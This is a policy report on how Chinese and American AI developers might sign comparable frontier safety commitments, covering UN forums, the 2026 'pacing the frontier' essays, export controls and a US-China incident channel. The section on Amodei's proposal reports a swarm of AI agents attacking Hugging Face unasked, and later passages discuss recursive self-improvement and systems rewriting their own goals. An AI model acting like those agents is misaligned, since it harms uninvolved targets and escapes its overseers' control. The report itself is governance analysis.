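Chinese and American companies have signed at least one AI agreement with a UN agency. In February 2024, three months before the Seoul AI summit, eight signatories at a forum in Slovenia agreed with UNESCO to apply its recommendation on the ethics of AI. The signatories, which included Microsoft, Salesforce and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, committed to looking for harmful effects of AI and preventing or remedying them. However, Lenovo does not develop frontier models, and the agreement set no thresholds for dangerous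 capabilities.

Other promises in UN venues have had little to do with safety. At ITU's AI for Good summit in 2024, ZTE (2024), the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, promised to work with more than 1,000 partners to explore the boundaries of AI. It was ZTE's fourth pledge under an ITU digital development scheme, according to Mobile World Live's *ZTE underlines the importance of AI frontiers* (2024). In 2026 ITU was promoting a pledge on climate-conscious AI for the COP31 climate conference. At the Global Dialogue, Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge. Companies might reasonably be asked to sign it, but it would cover a different danger from those in the Seoul text.

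People who work on frontier safety meet at these events. In July 2025 AI for Good put Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua on a panel with Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for Western developers. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025), Meserole praised the Seoul commitments as one of the most promising approaches, and Zhang called for research to establish red lines, thresholds and warning systems. They seemed to agree on a good deal, and could naturally have discussed extending either of the pledges that Chinese firms have signed. The session lasted half an hour and included no requests to companies.

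### CAICT's evaluation initiative

The most relevant Chinese proposal at the 2026 AI for Good summit was CAICT's International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems. It calls on organisations worldwide to pool their testing capabilities and benchmarking resources. A foundation model is a large general model on which others build applications. CAICT apparently launched the initiative at a workshop on 8 July. According to Future Ethics (2026), the workshop's topics included evaluation methods, global benchmarking and routes to international standards.

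The initiative builds on recommendation F.748.44, which ITU adopted in March 2025 and which its backers bill as the world's first international standard for benchmarking foundation models. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that they are now turning it into a testing system, which they describe as global public infrastructure.

Here a UN agency hosts the forum, while a Chinese state-affiliated body leads the drafting. That should suit Chinese developers, since CAICT already tests several of their models at home. An American developer might object that the tests are not neutral even though the venue is, because whoever chooses the tests influences what counts as safe.

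American companies could respond by taking part in ITU, which, unlike most UN agencies, admits companies as members and lets them help write its standards. But Arnaud Taddei of the American chip company Broadcom, who chairs an ITU study group on cybersecurity, complained at the summit that Western executives no longer knew what ITU was, whereas the Chinese had planned and organised their participation. Two new ITU groups, on robots and on verifying the identity of AI agents, have somewhat broader support. Their backers include Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales and the French and Korean governments.

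CAICT's initiative is closer to a call for cooperation than to a safety commitment. It is unclear whether any developer has joined, and pooling benchmarks would not oblige a company to delay a model that did badly on them. Shared benchmarks could still help make later promises comparable. For example, if a Chinese and an American company both promised to test for cyberattack skills, buyers would learn more if both used the same test.

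### The AI for Good Global Commission

ITU also has a body that includes company leaders, the AI for Good Global Commission, which launched in July 2026 with 44 founding members. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, chair it. ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General Launch AI for Good* lists all the founding members.

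| Type of member | Number | Who they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 8 | Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Singapore, Togo |
| International organisations | 6 | African Union, ITU, UN Development Programme, UNESCO, World Intellectual Property Organization, World Trade Organization |
| Companies that train AI models | 7 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Sakana AI |
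| Other technology companies | 4 | FYI.AI, Grab, Qualcomm, Salesforce |
| Telecoms | 6 | Bharti Enterprises, GSMA (the operators' association), MTN, Orange, Vodafone, ZTE |
| Other business and finance | 11 | Accenture, Adecco, ArcelorMittal, Bel Group, FedEx Dataworks, Fusion Fund, LSEG, Pfizer, Reliance Industries, Roche, Social Capital |
| Non-profit bodies | 2 | The B Team, Human Technology Foundation |

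Xu Ziyang, the chief executive of ZTE, is the only head of a China-based company among them. None of the eight main Chinese developers has a seat, but ZTE signed the Chinese industry pledge. Six of the seven companies in the third row signed the Seoul text, so the UN-sponsored body now includes signatories of each.

The imbalance is hard to interpret. ITU may not have invited Alibaba or DeepSeek, they may have declined, or nobody may have thought of them as natural partners for a body about connecting the poor. The Commission is modelled on an earlier one on broadband, and its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. According to the AI for Good Global Commission website, more commissioners are due to join, so a Chinese developer could still be among them.

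Stokel-Walker points out that the American and Chinese governments are both absent from the Commission. American executives take part anyway, which suggests that Washington's dislike of global governance does not extend to every body with a UN name. The Commission meets once a year, at the AI for Good summit. It cannot make rules, and its members accepted no duties by joining. Academics and civil society groups, the people most likely to ask a company whether it had kept a promise, complained in an open letter that the Commission left them out.

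### An international standard modelled on the IAEA

Several people in Shanghai suggested to Graylin an evaluation standard modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and possibly linked to the UN. It would require more of developers than anything in the existing UN track, though how much more depends on which part of the IAEA its proponents had in mind.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, publishes safety standards for nuclear plants, which most states apply voluntarily, and sends experts to review a plant when a government invites them. It also inspects nuclear material under binding agreements to check that states are not diverting it to weapons. A standard for evaluating AI safety seems closer to the agency's voluntary safety work than to its inspections. Governments would accept a voluntary system more easily, but developers and their governments could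 then choose which models the reviewers saw.

Either version would need agreement on what to test. Because *anquan* covers so much, the standard would have to name specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids.

The body would also need deep access to models. Graylin and colleagues include Triolo's account of what evaluators need beyond sending questions to a finished product: the model at different stages of training, data on its internal activity, and knowledge of how its makers built and run it. China's draft export rules could require a licence for such access. The United States would hardly be more willing to let an agency with Chinese staff examine unreleased American models.

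Staffing would be a problem too. Triolo observes that institutions that train frontier models acquire expertise that outside testers cannot easily reproduce. The best-qualified people therefore work for the companies being tested or for competing laboratories. A UN agency would have to pay enough to hire some of them, and would need many chips to run tests.

Some of the work would have to be secret even from member states. A good test of whether a model can help make weapons contains information that might be useful to someone making them, and a report on a model's weaknesses also shows how to attack it. An agency that shared its full results with 193 governments could create the danger it was meant to prevent. The IAEA already protects confidential information about nuclear sites, so the problem is not new, but secrecy would rule out the openness that people usually expect of the UN.

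Checking for hidden violations would be harder for AI than for nuclear material. Inspectors can measure uranium and compare the result with a state's declaration, but a developer can copy a model to another server in minutes, and a reviewer who has examined one version doesn't know what else the company has trained. An agency that checked for hidden violations would probably need to monitor large computing facilities as well as models, and no government has offered to allow that.

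Finally, the agency would need the United States and China, which account for most of the computing power. The IAEA grew out of an American proposal in 1953, and both the United States and the Soviet Union were members from the start. The American government now opposes international bodies that write AI rules, and Graylin's Chinese contacts doubted that government's word.

One attractive idea from the IAEA's history is that states that accept its checks can also get help with peaceful nuclear technology, such as cancer treatment. A similar bargain in AI could offer developing countries computing power and training along with a safety-testing system, which might win over the governments that ranked capacity building first. A Chinese company, though, would be complying with its own government's law, so its willingness to sign would no longer matter.

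The agency might still be useful to Chinese companies as a referee, much as the test ban's monitoring organisation was to Beijing in 2026. If American officials called a Chinese developer's model dangerous, the developer might value a test result from Geneva more than one from Shanghai.

### Switzerland and the 2027 summit

Switzerland will host the next global AI summit, in Geneva in 2027. Switzerland belongs to neither NATO nor the EU, so it is neutral in the sense used here. The summit matters more for company commitments than the UN Dialogue because it is part of the series that produced the Seoul text.

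The Swiss plans so far are cautious. Ambassador Thomas Schneider said at New Delhi that Switzerland wanted to make a substantive contribution and not merely stage a show. According to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*, he intends to build on existing work at the UN, the OECD and earlier summits without duplicating it. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Schneider said that governments and others were already sending ideas for the agenda. He announced no new company pledge.

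To avoid duplication, the Swiss could ask more companies to join the existing Seoul commitments. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek could then sign a text they had not signed before, under a neutral host. That would be a better test of the forum than anything in the UN track, provided that the text stayed the same and the organisers said publicly whom they had invited. The test would still be imperfect because of the text's British and Korean origins.

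The Swiss could instead seek the widest possible agreement, as India did. Stuart Russell, who has campaigned for binding rules, called the New Delhi commitments "not completely inconsequential". A declaration that 86 governments can sign within a week of talks is unlikely to contain a promise that would make a developer stop training a model.

### Singapore

Singapore is another plausible host for a company commitment. It has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, and many Chinese technology companies have offices there. Chinese visitors also do not have to justify travelling to a rival's capital.

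The best example of Singapore's role is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference that the government hosted in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part. The text divides research into three areas: assessing a system's risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and controlling them once they are in use. It also argues that competitors have an interest in sharing some safety research, because a serious accident would harm all of them.

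Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University helped plan the conference with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. These four have also signed statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so the conference brought together people who were already meeting in Venice and Beijing. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta also attended. The best-known Chinese participants came from universities and state research institutes, and there is little sign that the main Chinese developers played a comparable part. The Consensus recommends research, so endorsing it created no duty to test or withhold a model.

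Singapore is also less neutral than its reputation suggests. It belongs to the international network of government evaluators, whose ten members, according to the UK AI Security Institute, include Britain, the United States and the European Union but not China. It has also stayed out of WAICO. Chinese officials might therefore see a testing scheme run from Singapore as an extension of the Western network. But Singapore's membership also puts it in a good position to share the network's methods with Chinese evaluators, and Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses British testing software.

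### Room for everyone and little to sign

Neutral venues can bring Chinese officials, American executives and small states to the same meeting, which neither the G7 nor Shanghai has managed. But such broad attendance makes it harder to agree on substance. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, told the AI for Good summit that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker. ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

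The need for consensus is only part of the explanation, because a company pledge doesn't require the consent of 193 governments. A UN agency could publish a text and invite developers to sign it, much as UNESCO did in Slovenia. UN agencies haven't done this for frontier risks, probably because their members mostly ask for training and computing power, which gives the agencies little reason to antagonize the companies that can provide them.

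The absence of Chinese signatures on UN safety commitments is poor evidence about neutral forums, because nobody has presented Chinese developers with a demanding text in Geneva or Singapore that they could refuse. Chinese officials' enthusiasm for the UN is equally weak evidence that the developers would accept such a text, because the UN has not yet asked them for anything difficult.

Technical standards may be the more practical route in the meantime. A company can follow a standard and say so without signing anything, and a government can ask for it when buying a model. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, another standards body, argued in Geneva that international standards give companies credibility and access to markets. That would be a commercial gain that being on the Seoul list never offered Zhipu. However, ITU decides each step by consensus,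 as its standards director, Seizo Onoe, says in a foreword for ITU (2025), and a benchmark can only measure a model. A promise to withhold a model that did badly would be separate, and no UN body has yet asked developers for one.

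## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI and the US-China channel

UN agencies avoided asking developers to hold back models, but in the autumn of 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI argued publicly that companies should slow the development of the most capable models. Both wanted the United States to coordinate with China. Their slogan, "pacing the frontier", was also the title of an open letter from July. Chinese officials and experts replied, some of them at a conference in China, so their answers give some idea of how a demanding American proposal is received there.

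### What Amodei proposed in September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the most detailed proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he thought this had made progress drastically faster since the summer. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

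Pacing, as he uses the word, doesn't mean halting training. Developers would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check training processes as well as finished models, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.
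2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible, and take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

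Chinese developers enter the plan only at the third step, and only through their government. Amodei said the steps need not happen strictly in order, but if they did, American and allied companies would have written the standards before anyone discussed them with China.

He also attached conditions. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backed restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's model. He seems to think that a lead gives a company time to be cautious. If a Chinese company were only a few weeks behind, an American company that spent two months on safety work would lose its lead. A Chinese developer reading the essay would see that he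 wanted Chinese companies to have fewer chips and less access to American models, and offered nothing definite in return.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei. He also suggested to Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

### The White House Accord

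On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Amodei later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators for the whole industry.

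All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, as had three Chinese firms. The accord has no Chinese signatories, but there is no sign that the White House invited any.

The accord has more in common with the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024 than with the Seoul text, because in both the accord and the pledge an official or state-affiliated body gathered its own country's companies. The main difference in content is the outside auditor, which the Chinese pledge lacks. A Chinese company probably could not have signed the accord even if it had liked every clause, because it would have been accepting an American president's terms at a ceremony in his honour. Washington and Beijing each now have a domestic text, but neither text binds the other country's companies, so a developer worried about foreign competitors gets no reassurance from either.

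### The November essays

Amodei and Altman each published another essay on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated the third step more bluntly, writing that the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not be the first to build the technology.

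Most of the essay concerns American legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises the five principles he proposed for companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also publish serious incidents.
- A government body, or a third party it approves, would test and audit models. The authorities could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to society was unacceptable.
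- Independent evaluators would have access similar to that of employees.
- After a large jump in capability, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait.
- Safety and security standards would rise with a model's capabilities, and the authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that fell short.

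Anthropic has taken smaller steps in the same direction. It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its security was still inadequate. It is also testing a 14-day waiting period during which it won't use a new frontier model in research meant to make the next one more capable. Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed its internal development "at a real competitive cost", as quoted in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

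| Text | What it would ask of American developers | What it would mean for Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 12 September | Embedded evaluators, common standards, limits on the rate of progress | Possible coordination through their government; fewer chips and less access to American models |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Nothing |
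| Amodei, 30 November | Risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a 60 to 90 day wait, standards that rise with capability | Coordination through their government, with export controls still in place |
| Altman, 30 November | More coordination between leading developers | No specific request reported |

None of these texts was a pledge that DeepSeek or Alibaba could have signed. An American law might apply to them if they offered models in the United States, but the Chinese government would have to agree to a slowdown inside China.

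### An equal delay and an unequal lead

The 60 to 90 day wait is the clause that would matter most if the two governments ever copied the proposal into an agreement. Applying it equally would slow both countries' developers without helping the one behind catch up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American and a Chinese developer each need six months to build a new generation of models, and the American finishes each generation six months earlier. If the rule adds three months to both cycles, the American company still finishes every generation six months ahead. If a chip shortage adds another month to each of the Chinese company's cycles, the gap grows to nine months after three generations. Because export controls don't affect the two companies equally, an equal wait wouldn't satisfy the Chinese one.

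The waiting rule could also favour Chinese developers. It restricts the use of AI to build better AI, which the leading American companies probably rely on most. A Chinese company whose engineers still do most of the work might lose little from a 90-day wait while its competitors lost a lot. It would then be better off with the rule, provided that the Americans complied and Washington didn't tighten the chip controls in the meantime, but Chinese developers have good reason to doubt both conditions.

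### The first Chinese replies

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, China's Foreign Ministry said that fearmongering would only disrupt global AI governance. The same day, the state newspaper China Daily called the executives' agreement a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The editorial compared their plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

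That comparison is the clearest complaint about procedure in the debate, and it is close to what advocates of Chinese-hosted forums would predict. Someone who objects to the rules being set beforehand might accept the same rules if China had helped write them.

Other Chinese critics focused more on substance, and changing the host would not answer their objections. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, pointed out that Amodei admits a global slowdown would need China's cooperation but wants restrictions on its chips, computing power and models. Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'* reports his remarks from the state-run Global Times, along with those of Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen. Liu thought that talk of a Chinese threat raised barriers to entry and helped American AI companies justify their valuations.

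Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) makes the commercial version of the argument. The executives' companies were adding computing power, building new models and preparing stock market listings while the executives called for a slowdown. State media have an obvious interest in this reading, but some Westerners who worry about AI risk are suspicious too. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence, which induces others to race. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence of sincerity, because it probably cost the company something. The slowdown of a year or two that Amodei thinks could be useful would cost far more.

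The American government had not accepted the proposal either. Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because the United States would lose its competitive edge over China. Qi also quotes Chinese experts who thought that both American camps wanted to contain China. A Chinese company that agreed to slow down in September would therefore have accepted a restraint that neither Beijing nor Washington supported.

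Beijing took the underlying danger more seriously than these replies suggest. Also on 14 September, China released an updated AI safety governance framework, drafted under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. It describes a tendency towards recursive self-improvement and calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction may exceed human control. The same danger had led Amodei to call for a slowdown, which the Foreign Ministry was dismissing as fearmongering.

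It is unclear whether any of the eight main Chinese developers has responded to the proposals in its own name. The prominent replies came from officials, editorial writers, analysts and academics. After the Foreign Ministry's statement, companies had little reason to speak, because agreeing with the proposals would have been politically risky at home and disagreeing would have added nothing to the official position. Silence from DeepSeek or Zhipu is therefore poor evidence of what their founders think about a slowdown.

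### Chips, listings and supply chains

The asymmetry Chinese participants raise most often is American restrictions on technology. In Shanghai in July, Chinese contacts told Graylin that export controls and listings had replaced tariffs as their main grievance, and some thought the chip controls made AI less safe. According to Graylin and colleagues, they argued that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to test less thoroughly, so the United States would let them have more if it really cared about safety.

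This argument is partly convincing, since testing a large model takes computing power. But a developer needs hardly any chips to write a safety framework, and none of the three Chinese signatories at Seoul has published one. Companies could also use extra chips to train more capable models, and the argument includes no commitment to spend them on safety.

The American case for export controls rests on who should lead in AI. Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for the technology. It considers computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and credits the controls with defending a substantial American and allied lead in it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes this thinking and traces it partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling access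 to computing power. It also describes a widespread belief in Washington that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins.

Experts also disagree about whether the controls work. Graylin heard in Shanghai that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Supporters say the controls were meant to create this gap. Critics reply that Chinese companies have learned to train abroad and to use their chips more efficiently, and will keep those skills even if Washington changes its policy. Graylin thinks the controls impose real costs, but that further tightening would achieve less and damage trust more.

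The United States tightened its chip controls anyway on 16 November, with new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from reaching advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* reports the American reasoning that firms could use these data centres to get round the existing controls. According to Graylin's contacts, Chinese developers still trained their frontier models largely on advanced American chips, through offshore partners. If they were right, the new rules affect the training runs that a joint slowdown would cover, and a Chinese developer could reasonably feel that Washington was already slowing it down without its agreement.

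#### The Entity List

The Entity List is narrower than the chip controls because it names particular organisations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. According to AI Frontiers, organisations are usually listed for ties to foreign military activity. The list does not forbid non-commercial contact, but its limits are unclear in a technical field like AI, so an American company may avoid even permitted exchanges. Because the academy belongs to CnAISDA, its listing makes joint testing between that network and American developers harder to arrange.

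The US Commerce Department also added a developer, Zhipu, to the Entity List in January 2025, saying that its research helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments eight months earlier. A safety pledge would do little to address concerns about military use, but any Chinese company that hoped to improve its standing in Washington this way could see that signing had not protected Zhipu.

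The request Graylin heard most often was for Washington to take companies off its restrictive lists. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against designations they considered unjustified. His contacts described removal as a small concession for the United States and highly symbolic for Beijing. This offer would be an awkward test of the forum's importance because it would restore a company's standing and its business at the same time. If Alibaba signed a strict commitment after Washington removed it from a list, nobody could tell how much pride and how much money had influenced its decision.

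Sceptics in Washington object that removal would give away real capability in return for goodwill. Graylin thinks a trial with a few non-sensitive companies would be worthwhile anyway, because the United States could check the results and reverse the decision.

#### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led coalition, with members such as Japan, South Korea and Britain, that cooperates on supply chains for critical minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. The United States wants to reduce members' dependence on suppliers that could use that dependence to pressure them. China is not a member. The coalition could make export controls harder for Chinese developers to get round, since several of the countries that might otherwise supply them belong to it. It is a weaker grievance than the Entity List in one respect, because it does not list Chinese companies and so gives them no listing to ask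 Washington to remove.

### The forum in Hong Kong

Two days after the November essays appeared, Chinese experts discussed them at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology hosted the forum with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore, so it was Chinese-hosted apart from the Singaporean partner. The South China Morning Post made the remarks public, and the Free Press Journal and others relayed its report.

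Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, gave the reply that made headlines: "Development is paramount." He did not want restrictions to hold back AI because of one concern or another, but he thought regulators could restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

The exception concerns loss of control, the subject on which Graylin expected proposals to fail in China. It overlaps with the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on in Beijing in 2024. But Gao's wording would be hard to apply. Developers are often surprised by what a large model can do, so a reader could conclude that most such models exceed their design or that none do, depending on how strictly they read the wording.

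Gong Ke, who heads a national institute for AI development strategy, thought that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful figures with vested interests. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. The comparison arguably supports Amodei's position as much as Gong's, because aviation authorities keep a new airliner out of service until it has passed their tests. Amodei wants American authorities to have similar power over AI models. But he would also let them block training and internal use, whereas aviation authorities do not usually stop manufacturers from designing new aircraft.

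Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated, was more worried. He warned that leading companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it. If he is right, a promise to stop at a threshold, whether in the Seoul text or a successor, may take effect too late. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that he believed recursive self-improvement was already under way in the industry and leaned towards better oversight of models' behaviour rather than slower development.

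The panellists were much more supportive of cooperation on incidents, which they thought Beijing and Washington could pursue through the dialogue and notification mechanism the two governments had announced in September. Gong wanted companies to be legally required to report incidents. He also urged the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

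On Chinese territory, Chinese experts rejected the demanding American proposal and supported a less demanding, reciprocal one. This doesn't support the strong claim about forums, but it was a weak test. Only the discussion had moved to Hong Kong; the drafting was still done in California. Nobody asked the panel to sign anything, and none of the quoted speakers runs a company that would have had to slow down.

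State approval could also explain the whole pattern. In September, the Foreign Ministry had condemned the slowdown and Xi had agreed to the incident mechanism. Advisers close to the government might have taken the same positions in London. Gong's call for mandatory reporting is probably more informative, since nothing in the September announcement obliged him to go that far.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

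Trump received Xi in Washington on 24 September, and the two governments then announced an AI dialogue and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. The United States called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to the term, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

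Separate names are an easy way to save face, since neither government has to use the other's vocabulary at home. They could cause trouble later if they reflect different ideas of what the subject includes. American officials might expect to discuss only the most advanced systems, while Chinese officials might also bring up deepfakes or harmful content.

The incident channel needs a more precise definition than the dialogue does. The attack on Hugging Face convinced Amodei that the industry should slow down, but it hurt nobody, did little economic damage and involved two US-based companies. Washington would not have had to report it under an agreement that covered only incidents with serious harm or foreign victims. If the agreement had instead covered every case in which AI agents attacked a target that nobody had assigned to them, Washington would have had to report it, and Beijing would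 have had to report a similar incident at Alibaba or Moonshot. Because *anquan* is a broad term, there is also a risk that one side reports political content while the other reports escaped agents.

Incident reporting would burden a developer far less than a slowdown. The developer would have to notice an incident, tell its own government and answer questions, but it could keep training. Both sides would have the same duty, and each would learn from the other's reports. Graylin and colleagues heard a similar proposal in Shanghai for a shared vocabulary of incidents, with the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a precedent. But a report can embarrass the company or reveal a weakness that others could exploit, so governments would be tempted to withhold the worst cases. Reports would also come only after an accident had happened, and they would not restrict the model responsible.

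Amodei applauded the White House for setting up what he called an incident reporting hotline, and the Hong Kong panel wanted the US and Chinese governments to put it into practice. The channel is the only measure in this debate that both an American developer and Chinese experts have publicly supported. The agreement is between the two governments, so no developer had to sign anything.

The status of the US-China dialogue is uncertain after the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen in November. The next exchange was due by that month. China's chair of the APEC senior officials said on 17 November that members had reached an important consensus on AI, including its safe deployment. But the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI at the summit, according to the Free Press Journal.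 Lower-ranking officials may have met without announcing it. Graylin had warned in the summer that the United States lacked both the people to run a technical arrangement with China and the domestic political coalition to sustain one, and he thought Washington should fix that first.

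## Ways to write one commitment for two sets of firms

Governments can exchange incident reports without companies' signatures, but a safety commitment needs them. The White House Accord has only American signatories, and the Chinese industry pledge has only Chinese ones. Drafters who want comparable duties for both countries' developers could open one text for signature in two cities, align two separate texts, have each side accept the other's tests, or give the text to a neutral party to keep. They could also combine these designs.

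### One text opened in two cities

Companies would sign the same text in either of two cities, such as Shanghai or San Francisco, and appear on a single list. Governments signed the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in a similar way, in London, Moscow or Washington. A Chinese founder would not need permission to travel to a Western capital, and an American chief executive would not have to appear on a stage in Shanghai. Holding the whole ceremony in Shanghai would reduce the loss of face for Chinese companies but increase it for American ones, whereas using two cities could reduce it for both.

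The main difficulty is the negotiation, because both groups must accept every word. Drafters often settle disputed points with vague wording, and vague promises are hard to check. The Chinese companies' industry pledge omits a promise to withhold dangerous models. If they refused to make that promise here, the drafters would have to drop the clause or proceed without those companies. An American developer would also be signing the same document as Zhipu, which is on the US Entity List, and the developer's lawyers might advise against it.

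### Parallel texts with a published matching table

Each group could instead keep its own text, while a joint working group published a table showing which clauses match. Graylin and colleagues report an argument for this approach from a Shanghai session on cooperation over advanced AI. Speakers there drew on private international law, the rules that decide which country's law governs a cross-border dispute. Countries with different marriage laws can still recognise each other's marriages, provided they have rules for connecting the two systems.

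There is a partial precedent in arms control. According to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*, twelve NATO members each signed a separate agreement with Moscow on preventing incidents at sea. The Soviet Union didn't have to sign anything with the alliance as a whole.

A matching table for AI might begin like this, using the rules that Zhang and colleagues describe:

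| Subject | China | United States or European Union | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Not required | California requires large frontier developers to publish one and follow it | None |
| Tests before release | Security assessment for many public services, mostly on content, discrimination and reliability | The EU's voluntary code covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Timing matches, most dangers do not |
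| Loss of control | A non-binding national framework names it as a risk to prevent | The EU code requires developers to prepare for it | Same danger, unequal force |
| Serious incidents | Guidelines set four levels of severity and call for swift action | The EU code sets deadlines, such as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Partial, until both use the same severity scale |

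The last row is probably the easiest to complete. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, American state laws and Chinese frameworks already converge on prompt incident reporting.

Parallel texts address the complaint that one side is imposing its rules, since no company signs a foreign document. Each government can also approve its own companies' text. But readers could mistake a partial match for an equivalent duty, and the working group would have to revise the table whenever either text changed. The design also gives developers little reassurance about competitors. If DeepSeek thought OpenAI had broken a clause in the American text, it would have nobody to complain to, because it would not be a party to that text.

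### Mutual recognition of tests

Under mutual recognition, each developer has its model tested at home and the other side accepts the result. Zeng and colleagues warn that the same model can get different verdicts under different risk classifications, benchmarks and red-team tasks. They therefore recommend starting by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and exploring mutual recognition gradually.

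The testing bodies could begin with one danger, such as a model's ability to write working attack code, and test the same openly released model, which they can download without the developer's permission. Suppose, hypothetically, that the Chinese body finds that the model completes 30 of 100 tasks and the American body finds 55. They would then look for the cause. One of them might have given the model extra software tools or turned off its safeguards. Zeng and colleagues want evaluators to distinguish a model's harmful capabilities from the risk that remains once its safeguards are working, which would remove one source of disagreement. Once the two bodies had reached similar results on several models, each could accept the other's reports and retest a few models at random.

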